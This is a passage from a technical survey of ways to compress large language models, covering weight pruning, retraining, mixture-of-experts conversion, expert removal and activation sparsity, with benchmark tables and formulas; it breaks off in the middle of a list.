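When SparseGPT or Wanda prunes LLaMA-7B, the 2:4 pattern does more damage than deleting 60% of the weights in freely chosen positions, even though it deletes only 50%. The pattern deletes two weights from every group of four, so if a group contains three important weights, at least one of them is lost.

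Light pruning barely reduces a model's performance. Wanda removed up to 30% of OPT-13B's weights without raising its perplexity. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of LLM Pruning for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade written reasoning on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. With a limit of 2,048 tokens of reasoning, a model that had lost 20% of its weights to Wanda scored 2.63, slightly above the unpruned model's 2.50. This suggests that pruning did little harm, though the difference is too small to show that it improves reasoning.

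Larger models also tolerate pruning better. Frantar and Alistarh used SparseGPT to remove half the weights of each OPT model. Perplexity rose from 27.7 to 36.9 in the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, but fell slightly from 8.35 to 8.21 in the largest. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that the large models have more parameters than they need.

The measured damage from pruning depends heavily on the test. After Wanda removed half of its weights, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on seven mostly simple tests of reading and common sense fell from 59.7% to 56.2%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing earns 25%, its accuracy fell from 52.1% to 39.3%, which is a loss of nearly half its margin over guessing.

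In 2023 SparseGPT and Wanda looked about equally good, but they differ sharply on tests of long reasoning. When Lee and colleagues pruned only the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B to 2:4 sparsity, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 75.6% to 68.9% with SparseGPT and to 6.7% with Wanda. Seed-OSS-36B, another reasoning model, averaged 73.9% on the four tests before pruning, 65.2% after SparseGPT and 9.9% after Wanda. One plausible reason is that these models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and an early mistake can make the rest wrong, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one decision.

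Milder pruning kept most of this ability. Seed-OSS-36B, pruned with SpenseGPT+, averaged 70.4% with 37.5% of its feed-forward weights set to zero and 73.1% with 25% set to zero.

A smaller dense model is an alternative to pruning a large one. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA-65B with half its weights removed, in no fixed pattern, scored 66.7% on the seven simple tests, compared with 65.4% for the dense LLaMA-30B. The smaller dense model generally did better when the weights were removed in a 2:4 or 4:8 pattern, the only options here that GPUs might exploit.

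### Training the mask and the weights together

The simplest remedy is to prune once and then train the remaining weights. This fixes the mask before training starts, so training can't restore a weight that was pruned by mistake. MaskLLM instead learns the mask and keeps the weights at their old values. Several newer methods learn both the mask and the weights.

*Pruning Large Language Models with Semi-Structural Adaptive Sparse Training* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes Adaptive Sparse Trainer (AST), a method that keeps all the weights in memory throughout training. At regular intervals, AST masks the two smallest weights in each group of four. The network computes its outputs without the masked weights, but they still receive updates, along with a pull towards zero that grows stronger during the first quarter of the run. If a masked weight matters, its updates tend to point the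 same way each time, so it can grow large enough to be unmasked despite the pull. The sparse network learns partly from the text and partly by matching the dense original's probabilities for the next token.

AST trained LLaMA-2-7B on about 7.5 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of its original training data. Its perplexity was 5.82, compared with 5.12 for the dense model and 11.02 for Wanda. MMLU accuracy fell from 45.3% to 37.9% with AST and to 27.6%, close to guessing, with Wanda. The gap of 1.16 percentage points on simpler tests in the paper's abstract is for a model with an extra 12.5% of weights to make up for the deleted ones. The strict 2:4 model was 2.1 points behind the dense model, but it still scored 57.7%, compared with 52.1% for the best dense model of similar size to the sparse one.

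A weakness of AST is that a tiny update can change the mask and abruptly alter which weights the network uses. Suppose the mask keeps only the larger of two neighbouring weights, 1.01 and 1.00. If an update reverses their order, the network switches from computing with (1.01, 0) to computing with (0, 1.01).

The team's later method, Continuous Adaptive Sparse Trainer (CAST), avoids these jumps by using all the weights until the end of training. As Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, explain, it picks the two smallest weights of each group every ten steps and pushes them gradually towards zero. For a masked weight $\theta$, it replaces the usual averaged gradient $\mu_t$ with

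$$\tilde\mu_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\mu_t+\alpha_t\lambda\,\text{sign}(\theta),\qquad \alpha_t=t/T$$

At the start of a run of $T$ steps, the gradient alone determines the update. By the end, the push towards zero outweighs the gradient, and the masked weights are so small that deleting them makes almost no difference. This push is equally strong for large and small weights, whereas AST's is stronger for large ones. CAST also learns scaling factors that compensate for the shrinking weights and, like AST, uses the dense model as a teacher.

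The table shows results from the CAST paper for 2:4 sparsity. Accuracy is the average over seven simple tests.

| Method | Training tokens | LLaMA-2-7B accuracy | LLaMA-2-7B perplexity | LLaMA-3-8B accuracy | LLaMA-3-8B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense original | – | 57.2% | 5.12 | 59.7% | 5.76 |
| Wanda | none | 46.0% | 11.29 | 42.5% | 22.97 |
| MaskLLM | 2 billion | 52.1% | 6.72 | 54.0% | 8.50 |
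| Mask fixed, weights retrained | 10 billion | 54.7% | 5.78 | 57.4% | 7.26 |
| CAST | 7.5 billion | 55.9% | 5.58 | 58.4% | 6.85 |
| CAST, long run | 40 billion | 57.5% | 5.21 | 59.4% | 6.33 |

CAST with 7.5 billion tokens took about as much computing as plain retraining with 10 billion, because running the teacher adds about a third to the computing needed per token. Most of the recovery comes from retraining itself, since retraining with a fixed mask recovers 8.7 of the 11.2 points that LLaMA-2-7B loses when pruned with Wanda, and CAST recovers another 1.2. Elaborate scores for choosing which weights to remove matter most when no retraining follows. Huang and colleagues found that the rule for choosing the first mask made little difference after retraining, so they used weight magnitude.

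Training also narrows the gap between sparsity patterns. After AST training, one GPT-2 model had a perplexity of 31.1 with the 2:4 pattern and 30.2 with half the weights deleted and no restriction on their positions.

LLaMA-3-8B loses more to pruning than LLaMA-2-7B and recovers more slowly. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion, which probably left less slack in its weights. To estimate how much text a full recovery would take, Huang and colleagues fitted the loss after training on $D$ tokens with the formula

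$$L(D)=A+\frac{B}{D^{0.2849}}$$

with separate constants $A$ and $B$ for each model. With this exponent, halving the part of the loss that more training can still remove takes about eleven times as much text. They predict that the sparse network will match the dense one's perplexity after 95 billion tokens for LLaMA-2-7B, 56 billion for LLaMA-2-13B and 1.2 trillion for LLaMA-3-8B. The last figure lies thirty times beyond their longest run.

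Networks also learn new things during long training runs, which makes the results harder to interpret. After 40 billion tokens, the sparse LLaMA-2-7B scored 52.3% on MMLU, against 45.7% for the dense model. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain partly to their training text, which concentrates more on knowledge-heavy tasks than LLaMA-2's original data did. A fair comparison would train the dense model on the same 40 billion tokens. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts without giving answer options, the sparse model scored slightly lower than the original, 62.3% against 64.2%. LLaMA-3-8B, whose original training data was better, fell from 71.7% to 65.8% on the same test. Retention near or above 1 may therefore combine losses from pruning with gains from new text.

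Sparse Llama, the model in Qin's speed tests, came from a simpler procedure. According to PromptLayer's *Sparse-Llama-3.1-8B-2of4*, its developers pruned Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, then trained it for 13 billion tokens with the dense model as teacher, using a distillation method called SquareHead. In *2:4 Sparse Llama*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2025) report that the model kept 98% of the original's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard v1, and all of it after further training on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Most of the leaderboard's tests are multiple choice, so correct guesses raise the 98% figure.

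Removing more weights requires more retraining. Neural Magic's *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* lists two versions of Llama-2-7B in which the zeros can fall anywhere, one with 50% sparsity after retraining on 50 billion tokens and one with 70% after 150 billion.

### Removing whole neurons and layers

Deleting a neuron removes a row from one weight matrix and the matching column from the next. Deleting a layer removes all its matrices. Both save time without special hardware.

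Removing whole neurons does more damage per weight than removing individual weights, because nearly every neuron has some important weights that are deleted along with the unimportant ones. Any mask that deletes whole neurons is also a possible mask for deleting individual weights. So for the same number of deleted weights, the best choice of individual weights never has a larger layer-wise error than the best choice of neurons, and usually has a much smaller one.

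In *MOONSHOT* (2026), removing 10% of Llama-3.2-3B in whole structures lowered its average score on seven tests from 60.3% to 54.1% with the better of two methods. By comparison, Wanda removed 30% of OPT-13B's individual weights without changing its perplexity. When *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removed a quarter of Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose from 9.7 to 13.5 with the paper's own structured method and to 38.6 with ShortGPT, which prunes more coarsely by deleting entire layers. For the larger Qwen3-32B, perplexity rose from 7.6 to 9.1 with the paper's method and to 14.2 with ShortGPT.

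Larger models lose less accuracy here too. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed half of Qwen3-32B and lowered its average accuracy from 72.1% to 66.5%. The same pruning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.4% to 47.6%.

A developer who wants a smaller dense network may get better results from a model originally trained at that size than from pruning a larger one. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) narrowed the feed-forward layers of Qwen3.5-9B by 25% and 50% to match the widths of the original Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-2B. Each pruned model was less accurate than its smaller counterpart on every task. It also solved fewer problems when allowed hundreds or thousands of attempts at each, so extra attempts did not make up for the correct solutions that pruning had made rarer or eliminated. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems,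 removing only 5% of the width was enough to make the 9B model solve fewer problems than the 2B model when both had many attempts.

### How calibration data affects what is kept

Both SparseGPT and Wanda normally use 128 passages from C4, a large collection of web text. In Frantar and Alistarh's experiments, each passage was 2,048 tokens long, for a total of about 262,000 tokens. Using more text of the same kind barely improves the results. After Wanda removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights, the model's perplexity was 7.46 with a single passage and 7.26 with 2,048. With SparseGPT, perplexity fell from 10.22 to 7.20 over the same range, and nearly all of the gain came from the first 32 passages. SparseGPT needs more text because it estimates how every pair of inputs varies together, whereas Wanda needs only one number per input.

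The kind of calibration text also matters, because it determines the input norms and the correlations. In the row of four weights above, the second input had a norm of 5, which gave its weight the top score of 1.0. On different text the norm might be 0.5, which would lower the score to 0.1, and Wanda would delete this weight and keep the third and fourth. If an input is zero throughout the calibration text, every weight attached to it scores zero and is deleted first, however important it may be on other text. Web text contains few conversations in which an assistant turns down a harmful request, so a weight that matters mainly for refusals could easily get a low score.

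Some researchers therefore calibrate on text that resembles the intended use. Lee and colleagues calibrated SpenseGPT on 128 long samples of written reasoning. They warn that their choice of dense neurons may depend on that text and may not suit a different use. They leave the comparison with other texts to later work, so it is unclear how much of SpenseGPT's good performance on reasoning tests comes from the calibration data.

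In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models*, Sheth, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured importance on reasoning problems more directly. An attention layer consists of several heads, which run side by side. The researchers switched off one head at a time and recorded how much worse the model predicted the answers to several hundred problems in mathematics, general knowledge and science. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a few heads mattered a great deal, while most heads in layers 15 to 27 hardly mattered. The researchers then multiplied the size of each weight by a factor between 1 and 10, depending on the importance of its head, and deleted the weights with the lowest products.

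With 20% of the weights removed, the model scored 70.8% on the science questions, compared with 43.9% for Wanda, but 65.4% on the mathematics problems, compared with Wanda's 72.1%. Wanda scored only 59.5% on the mathematics problems when 10% of the weights were removed, so the measurements must be quite noisy. Sheth and colleagues state that Wanda used the same calibration data, so their comparison tests the scoring rule. It doesn't show how much a method gains from switching its calibration text from web pages to reasoning problems.

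## Turning a dense network into a mixture of experts

A mixture of experts keeps weights available for the rare inputs where they matter, whereas pruning deletes them for every input. Developers can build one from a trained dense network in two ways. They can copy a feed-forward layer several times, which can preserve the network's function exactly but adds parameters and keeps the computation per token the same or raises it. Or they can split the layer into pieces and run only some of them for each token, which reduces computation and adds no parameters except a small router, but nearly always changes the network's function.

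### The router and the weighted sum

The router is usually a single matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. Softmax turns its scores for a token's vector $x$ into shares that add up to one, and these shares are the weights in the sum over the $k$ selected experts:

$$p(x)=\text{softmax}(W_r x),\qquad y(x)=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_k(x)}p_i(x)\,f_i(x)$$

NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes the company's software for training large models, defines the layer this way.

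Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. A softmax over all four scores gives them shares of 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. If $k$ is 2, the first two experts run, and their shares add up to 0.83. Some models apply the softmax to the selected scores alone, which gives shares of 0.73 and 0.27 that add up to 1. When a mixture trains from scratch, its experts can adjust to either scale, but in a conversion the experts already exist, so the total matters.

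### Copying a layer

In the simplest form of upcycling, every expert starts as a copy of the trained feed-forward layer $f$. The attention layers carry over unchanged, and the router starts with random weights. Since all the experts compute the same thing, the output is

$$y(x)=\Big(\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}_k(x)}p_i(x)\Big)f(x)$$

If the selected shares add up to one, the layer returns exactly $f(x)$, whichever experts the router picks. The whole network then matches the dense one on every input, apart from rounding, which no form of pruning guarantees. It therefore keeps every disposition and any learned objective until training resumes.

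Without that normalization, the copy is not exact. For example, if the router scores eight experts equally, each gets a weight of 1/8, so two selected experts together produce a quarter of the dense output.

He, Khattar and colleagues (2024), in *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*, nevertheless got better results after training when they applied the softmax to all the scores. They suspect this is because normalizing over only the selected experts discards information. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give the same shares as scores of 12 and 11. With only one selected expert, the normalized share is always 1, so the router can't learn from it. The researchers therefore kept the unnormalized shares and enlarged the experts' weights to compensate.

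Copying the feed-forward layer takes a lot of memory. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) uses models whose feed-forward layers hold three-quarters of each block's weights. Making eight copies of the layer and running two per token multiplies a block's stored weights by 6.25 and the weights it uses per token by 1.75. The benefit is that the copies can learn different things during further training.

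### Keeping the layer complete when experts are small

Recent mixtures often have many small experts instead of a few large ones. Developers can build them from a dense layer by cutting it into slices and copying the slices. In an obvious version described by He and colleagues, the layer is cut into eight slices, each slice is copied eight times, and each token uses eight of the resulting 64 experts. The loss started very high and never fell to the dense model's level. A router that picks eight of the 64 experts at random gets one copy of every slice only about once in 260 tries. Usually some slices are repeated and others are missing.

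Their solution, which Megatron Core now includes, is to duplicate the router's weights along with the slices. In the smallest case, there are two slices, A and B, with two copies each. The router uses one row of weights for both first copies and another row for both second copies. A token might then produce these scores:

| Expert | A, first copy | B, first copy | A, second copy | B, second copy |
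|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The two highest scores belong to the first copies of A and B, which together make up the whole layer. The second copies may score higher for another token, but the router can pick two copies of A only if all four scores tie.

The output is still too small, however. With 64 experts and a nearly uniform router, each slice has a share of about 1/64, whereas the dense layer adds up its slices at full strength. For $C$ copies of $S$ slices and $k$ selected experts, He and colleagues multiply both weight matrices of every expert by

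$$c=\left(\frac{C\,S^2}{k}\right)^{1/3}$$

which is 4 in this case. Their 15-billion-parameter model uses the activation function squared ReLU, so making the first matrix 4 times larger makes the activations 16 times larger. The second matrix contributes another factor of 4, for a total of 64. The match with the dense model is exact only if the router's shares are exactly equal.

For SwiGLU, the more common design in current models, the scaling isn't exact even with equal shares. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which has passed through the curved Swish function. Doubling all the weights should make the neuron's contribution 8 times larger, but it becomes 9.6 times larger if the input to the Swish function was 1, and only 3.5 times larger if it was −1. He and colleagues found that the method still worked well on a SwiGLU model with two billion parameters.

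### Why identical experts are slow to specialize

Exact copying makes learning harder at first. If all the experts are identical and their shares add up to one, the output doesn't depend on the router's choice, so the router gets no gradient from the error in predicting text. The experts start to differ only because they process different tokens with different shares. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Marco-MoE* that identical experts struggle to specialize because their first gradients vary too little.

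He et al. found that the result depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When they continued training at the low rate from the end of pre-training, the experts stayed almost identical to the original layer, with a cosine similarity close to 1. Raising the rate to its original peak reduced the similarity to between 0.6 and 0.7 and eventually gave a lower loss. The training that makes upcycling worthwhile therefore also moves the network away from the function that copying had preserved. Studies of upcycling mostly measure loss and test scores after this training, not dispositions or learned objectives.

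Another remedy is to make the experts different from the start. For Marco-MoE, Jiang and colleagues cut each feed-forward layer of Qwen3-0.6B into four or eight slices, enlarged the weights, and copied the slices until each layer had 256 or 232 experts. They then used Drop-Upcycling, which picks random neurons in each copy and replaces their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The two resulting models store 17.3 and 8 billion parameters but use only 0.86 and 0.6 billion per token. Randomizing neurons makes the experts more varied, but the network no longer behaves exactly like the original. Only long training can repair the damage, and Jiang and colleagues trained on 5.1 trillion tokens.

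Few developers can afford that much training. *SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to work with little data. Each converted layer has a shared expert, which is an exact copy of the dense layer and runs for every token, and eight routed experts, two of which run per token. The routed experts start as small corrections to the shared one. Each routed expert copies the dense layer's input matrices, but its output matrix contains only some components of the original output matrix. These components come from singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. Shan and colleagues scale each expert's piece to a thousandth of the original matrix's size, so the network starts out almost unchanged even though its experts differ.

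SPRI was tested on translating English speech into 15 languages, with about 6,900 hours of training speech. The table shows how far each network's output probabilities were from the dense model's before training, how much the experts differed, and the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with reference translations) after training.

| Method | Divergence from dense model | Difference among experts | BLEU |
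|---|---|---|---|
| Dense model, fine-tuned | 0 | – | 19.66 |
| Plain copies | 1.64 | 0.01% | 17.19 |
| Copies with added noise | 1.64 | 2% | 18.36 |
| Drop-Upcycling | 4.93 | 99.99% | 18.85 |
| SPRI | 0.12 | 88.02% | 22.24 |

All the older methods did worse than fine-tuning the dense model, but the setup put them at a disadvantage. Shan and colleagues gave every method the same shared expert, and in their formula the routed experts' shares add up to one. A layer of plain copies therefore returns twice the dense output, once from the shared expert and once from the routed ones. This would explain why plain copies, which should match the dense model exactly, diverged from it by 1.64. SPRI avoids the doubling because its routed experts are tiny, so some of its advantage may come from keeping the output at the right scale.

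### Whether a dense start pays off

A mixture of experts built from copies of a dense model's layers usually outperforms the original model. Ethan He and colleagues trained Nemotron-4 15B on another trillion tokens, once as a dense model and once as a mixture of experts. The mixture scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the dense model. The extra text can't explain the gap, because both models trained on it.

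It is harder to show that a mixture built from copies beats one trained from scratch. Liew and colleagues trained dense models with up to a billion parameters on $D_1$ tokens, converted them, and trained the mixtures on $D_2$ more. The loss followed the formula

$$L=A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E$$

where all the constants are positive. A dense model that has trained for longer gives the mixture a lower starting loss. But the term with $\alpha_3$ means that the mixture then improves more slowly. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a thoroughly trained layer are already close to a good solution, which makes it harder for them to diverge.

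The fitted constants are for mixtures with eight experts, two of which run per token. Doubling $D_2$, the number of tokens used after conversion, shrinks the part of the loss that depends on the amount of text by 4 to 5%. For a mixture trained from scratch, doubling the text shrinks that part by about 11%, so this mixture starts out behind but can catch up. For a dense model with a billion parameters, the break-even point is about 4 billion tokens when $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal. At that point, a mixture trained from scratch on 4 billion tokens does as well as one that had 4 billion tokens as a dense model and 4 billion more after conversion. If no dense model exists yet, training the mixture directly is the better use of a fixed amount of computing.

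A dense model trained on far more text gives a longer head start. In the OLMoE study, Muennighoff and colleagues converted a dense model that had trained on 2 trillion tokens. A mixture trained from scratch caught up with the converted model after about 500 billion tokens and moved ahead at around 600 billion. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, cite this result to explain why the Allen Institute for AI trains its new mixtures from scratch. They did not find a dense start compelling because the institute's runs are far longer than 500 billion tokens. Conversion also ties the new model to the old one's design, and in the OLMoE study the dense model's older design made training less stable. Tao and colleagues say that conversion may still be attractive for a short run when a suitable dense model already exists.

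Marco-MoE's developers chose upcycling for a run about ten times as long as OLMoE's crossover point. Upcycling clearly sped up training in their own comparison, but this covered only 100 billion tokens, so it does not show whether the advantage lasted to the end of the run. Drop-Upcycling may have made the advantage last longer than plain copying would, since Tao and colleagues report that partly random experts can improve learning over long runs.

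### Cutting a layer into experts

A feed-forward layer's output is a sum with one term per neuron. If $h_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $v_j$ is the vector of its outgoing weights, then

$$f(x)=\sum_j h_j(x)\,v_j=\sum_{e}\ \sum_{j\in G_e}h_j(x)\,v_j$$

for any division of the neurons into groups $G_e$. Dividing the layer into groups changes nothing as long as every group runs. The saving comes from skipping some groups, and the error is the sum of all the terms in them. It is zero only if every skipped neuron is inactive or the skipped terms happen to cancel.

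How much error this causes depends on the grouping. Suppose a layer has four neurons and a single output, and we want to run two neurons per token. The neurons contribute the following amounts for two tokens:

| | 1st neuron | 2nd neuron | 3rd neuron | 4th neuron | Dense output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token P | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Token Q | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

If we group the first neuron with the fourth and the second with the third, one group gives 5.0 for token P and the other gives 3.5 for token Q, each with an error of 0.1. If we instead group the first with the second and the third with the fourth, the better group for each token gives only 3.1 for P and 2.1 for Q. Permanently pruning the second and third neurons would work for P but leave only 0.1 for Q.

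*MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of conversion. They split the feed-forward layers of trained models into groups of neurons and built routers to choose groups for each input. The converted models kept over 95% of their performance on various tasks while using 10 to 30% of the feed-forward parameters. With 25% of those parameters, the models ran twice as fast.

Later methods mostly differ in how they form the groups. *DOT-MoE* (Bamba, Chavan and colleagues, 2026) lists three common approaches. LLaMA-MoE divides the neurons at random and relies on long retraining. MoEfication groups neurons with similar incoming weights, and CMoE groups neurons that tend to be active together. None of these accounts for the outgoing weights $v_j$, which also determine how much a neuron contributes. In tests on single layers, older methods had 2 to 41 times the squared error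 of DOT-MoE.

DOT-MoE learns the groups of neurons and the router together while keeping the original weights frozen. It assigns an adjustable preference to each neuron-expert pair, and a balancing step ensures that each expert gets exactly 128 neurons. LLaMA-2-7B ends up with 86 experts per layer, of which 22 run for each token. Each token therefore uses about a quarter of the feed-forward weights, and about half of all weights once attention is included. For LLaMA-3-8B, learning the groups took less than three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

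With half its parameters active, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 7.99 on Wikipedia text. Bamba and colleagues list 10.17 for SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern and 9.84 for the best method that deletes whole structures. CAST, which retrains the weights, did better than all of these, at 5.58. Bamba and colleagues also report that DOT-MoE retains 90% of the dense model's performance on six tests, although guessing would score about 38% on them.

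In *ToMoE*, Gao, Hua and colleagues (2025) treat cutting a layer into experts as pruning that changes with the token. Each expert is a learned subset of the layer's neurons, and the router selects one subset to run for each token. The original weights again stay frozen, so a neuron left out for one token remains available for the next. Conversions like these reduce computation but not memory use, since the network still has to store all the weights.

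In *MASKerade* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the experts are different masks over one frozen layer. The main version learns four masks, each with its own 2:4 pattern, and runs two of them per token. Two passes with half the weights take as much arithmetic as one dense pass, so this version saves no computation. Each mask takes only about one bit per weight to store. But to use a GPU's 2:4 circuits, each mask would need its own compressed copy of the weights, and four copies would take more than twice the memory of the dense layer.

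MASKerade is meant for teaching a model new tasks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested it by training language models to answer questions about images. On GQA, one of five tests, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.0% before this training, 58.4% after ordinary training of its feed-forward layers, and 62.0% with MASKerade. ToMoE reached 58.5% in the same comparison while using 15% fewer parameters per token than the dense model, but on Gemma3-1B it scored 54.0%, against the dense model's 56.3%. MASKerade raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 36 points without changing the original weights, which shows that a network's behaviour can change even when those weights are frozen.

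### Removing experts again

A mixture of experts has to keep all its experts in memory, so developers often want to remove some of them later. REAP, a method from Lasby and colleagues, runs calibration data through the model and scores each expert by the average size of its contribution:

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}p_j(x)\,\lVert f_j(x)\rVert_2$$

$X_j$ is the set of tokens that the router sent to expert $j$. REAP deletes the experts with the lowest scores, and the router chooses among the rest. Because the score is an average over $X_j$ only, REAP can keep an expert that runs rarely but contributes a lot when it does.

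REAM, an alternative method, uses the same scores but merges the weaker experts into similar stronger ones by averaging their weights. This is harmless if the experts are still identical copies, but once they have specialized, a single average can't replace two experts that the router combined differently for each token.

Rasymas and Kvedaras (2026), in *Prune, Don't Merge*, compared the two methods on five tasks from Hostinger, a web-hosting company. They used Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, which both have 128 routed experts per layer, and retrained neither. The short tasks are classifying text or extracting a name from it, and the writing tasks are composing descriptions and email templates. The table gives average retention.

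| Model and tasks | REAP, 25% removed | REAM, 25% removed | REAP, 50% removed | REAM, 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, short tasks | 101.5% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, writing | 93.6% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 51.8% |
| Nemotron, short tasks | 96.0% | 89.1% | 79.9% | 79.0% |
| Nemotron, writing | 95.9% | 51.6% | 42.8% | 28.5% |

REAP was significantly better in 16 of 20 comparisons and REAM in two. The two methods scored within a point of each other on academic benchmarks for the same Qwen model. The larger gap here comes mostly from the writing tasks, where a single formatting error can make a long answer useless. Failures such as invalid code or text that never ended caused about nine-tenths of each significant loss on email templates. Nemotron's writing figures are less reliable because the original model scored only 12.8 out of 100 on those templates. None of the five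 tasks tests refusal, which removing experts can also affect.

*Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes the reverse conversion, from a mixture of experts to a small dense network. Selecting experts also worked better than averaging them in this direction, on all three models tested. A 3-billion-parameter dense model, built from a mixture with about 30 billion parameters and distilled on about 4 billion tokens, scored 6.3 points higher than one pruned from a dense model about as large as the mixture.

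## Making activations and attention sparse

A mixture of experts skips neurons in whole groups. A converted network can also skip individual neurons, through sparse activations, or earlier tokens, through sparse attention. In both cases the network keeps all its weights and selects what to skip separately for each token.

### Why zero activations save work

Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds $h_j v_j$, its activation times its outgoing weights, to the layer's output. If $h_j$ is zero, the GPU can skip the column of weights $v_j$.

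SwiGLU layers have three matrices of equal size, called gate, up and down. With $g_j$ and $u_j$ as the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices, the activation is

$$h_j=\text{Swish}(g_j\cdot x)\,(u_j\cdot x)$$

If the gate factor is zero, the GPU can skip both $u_j$ and $v_j$. It still has to compute the gate for every neuron to find out which factors are zero. With 75% of the neurons inactive, the GPU therefore reads 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2 of the layer's weights.

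Swish rarely produces such zeros. Its formula, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, gives −0.27 at $z=-1$ and still −0.03 at $z=-5$. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues measured the inputs to the down matrix in several trained models. They found that 97% were zero in OPT-6.7B, which uses ReLU, compared with 1% in Falcon-7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama-7B, which uses Swish.

### Replacing the activation function

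The early remedy was to restore ReLU as the activation function. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this in Falcon-7B and Llama-7B and trained both on 30 billion tokens. The share of zeros rose to 94% in Falcon and 62% in Llama, while average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% in Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% in Llama. The inputs to the activation function barely changed during this training, so a developer can estimate the final share of zeros from the share of inputs that are negative before training.

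Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, pushed the share of zero activations higher. They first replaced Swish with ReLU and trained the network further. They then added a training penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, and raised it gradually to give the network time to adapt. Finally, they set every activation below a small positive threshold to zero. LLaMA-2-7B ended up with 89.3% zeros and an average score of 38.5%, against 38.0% for the original.

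That average combines gains and losses. Code generation rose from 16.4% to 19.4%, while commonsense reasoning fell from 69.6% to 66.3%. The training text included instruction data, so the gains may come from that data rather than the conversion. ProSparse models ran up to 4.52 times as fast in PowerInfer. This program uses small networks to guess which neurons will be active, and a wrong guess can change the output.

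### Thresholds and trained gates

Later methods keep Swish and treat small activations as zeros. *Prox* (2026) notes that those that don't retrain the model differ mainly in which activations they use to choose neurons. CATS uses the gate factor. TEAL drops small inputs to each matrix, and R-Sparse does the same but corrects for the dropped inputs with little extra compute.

*SGA-Sparse* (Yin and Li, November 2026) compared these methods with one that trains the whole network to work with its own gate as the selector. The table shows average accuracy on eight simple tests for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which scores 67.7% when dense. Guessing would score about 35%.

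| Method | Training tokens | 75% sparsity | 85% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATS | none | 51.0% | 42.0% |
| TEAL | none | 56.3% | 43.0% |
| R-Sparse | none | 57.0% | 44.8% |
| SGA-Sparse | 30 billion | 66.0% | 65.0% |

Yin and Li made every method keep a fixed number of activations per token. The original threshold methods let this number vary, so fixing it may have reduced their accuracy.

Ranking neurons by their gate factor works poorly in an untrained conversion because it ignores the up factor. A neuron with a gate factor of 0.1 and an up factor of 30 has an activation of 3, while one with factors of 1 and 0.5 has an activation of only 0.5, yet ranking by gate keeps the second. In LLaMA-3.2-3B at 85% sparsity, ranking by the up factor was 9.8 points better before training, but ranking by the gate factor was 1.5 points better after 10 billion tokens of training. Yin and Li suspect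 that the up matrix can't easily rank the neurons and carry their values at the same time.

Their smallest model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, lost only 0.2 points on average at 75% sparsity, but the average hid larger changes on individual tests. The model gained 7.0 points on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and lost 4.6 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose from 9.7 to 12.4. As with CAST, a dense model trained on the same extra text would make a better comparison.

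Training also makes the network dependent on its sparsity level. Yin and Li's models were most accurate near the level they had trained at, and they performed worse when run with more active neurons. An operator can recover the original network by turning off activation sparsity, but only if the network has not been retrained.

### Choosing neurons before the layer runs

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual LLM Upcycling*, describe a way to reduce computation for all three matrices. A small predictor uses the layer's input to score all 14,336 neurons before any of the matrices is applied. The predictor needs little computation because it compresses the input to 448 numbers. The predictors for all 32 layers add only 0.26 billion parameters to a model of about 8 billion.

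The model follows the Qwen2.5 design. Huang, Shi and colleagues trained it as a dense network on 8 trillion tokens in texts of up to 8,000 tokens, then on about 3 trillion more in texts of up to 32,000. They then converted it in three stages.

1. **Predictor warm-up.** The predictor runs beside the network and learns to imitate the gate. Nothing else uses its output, so it has no effect on the network's answers.
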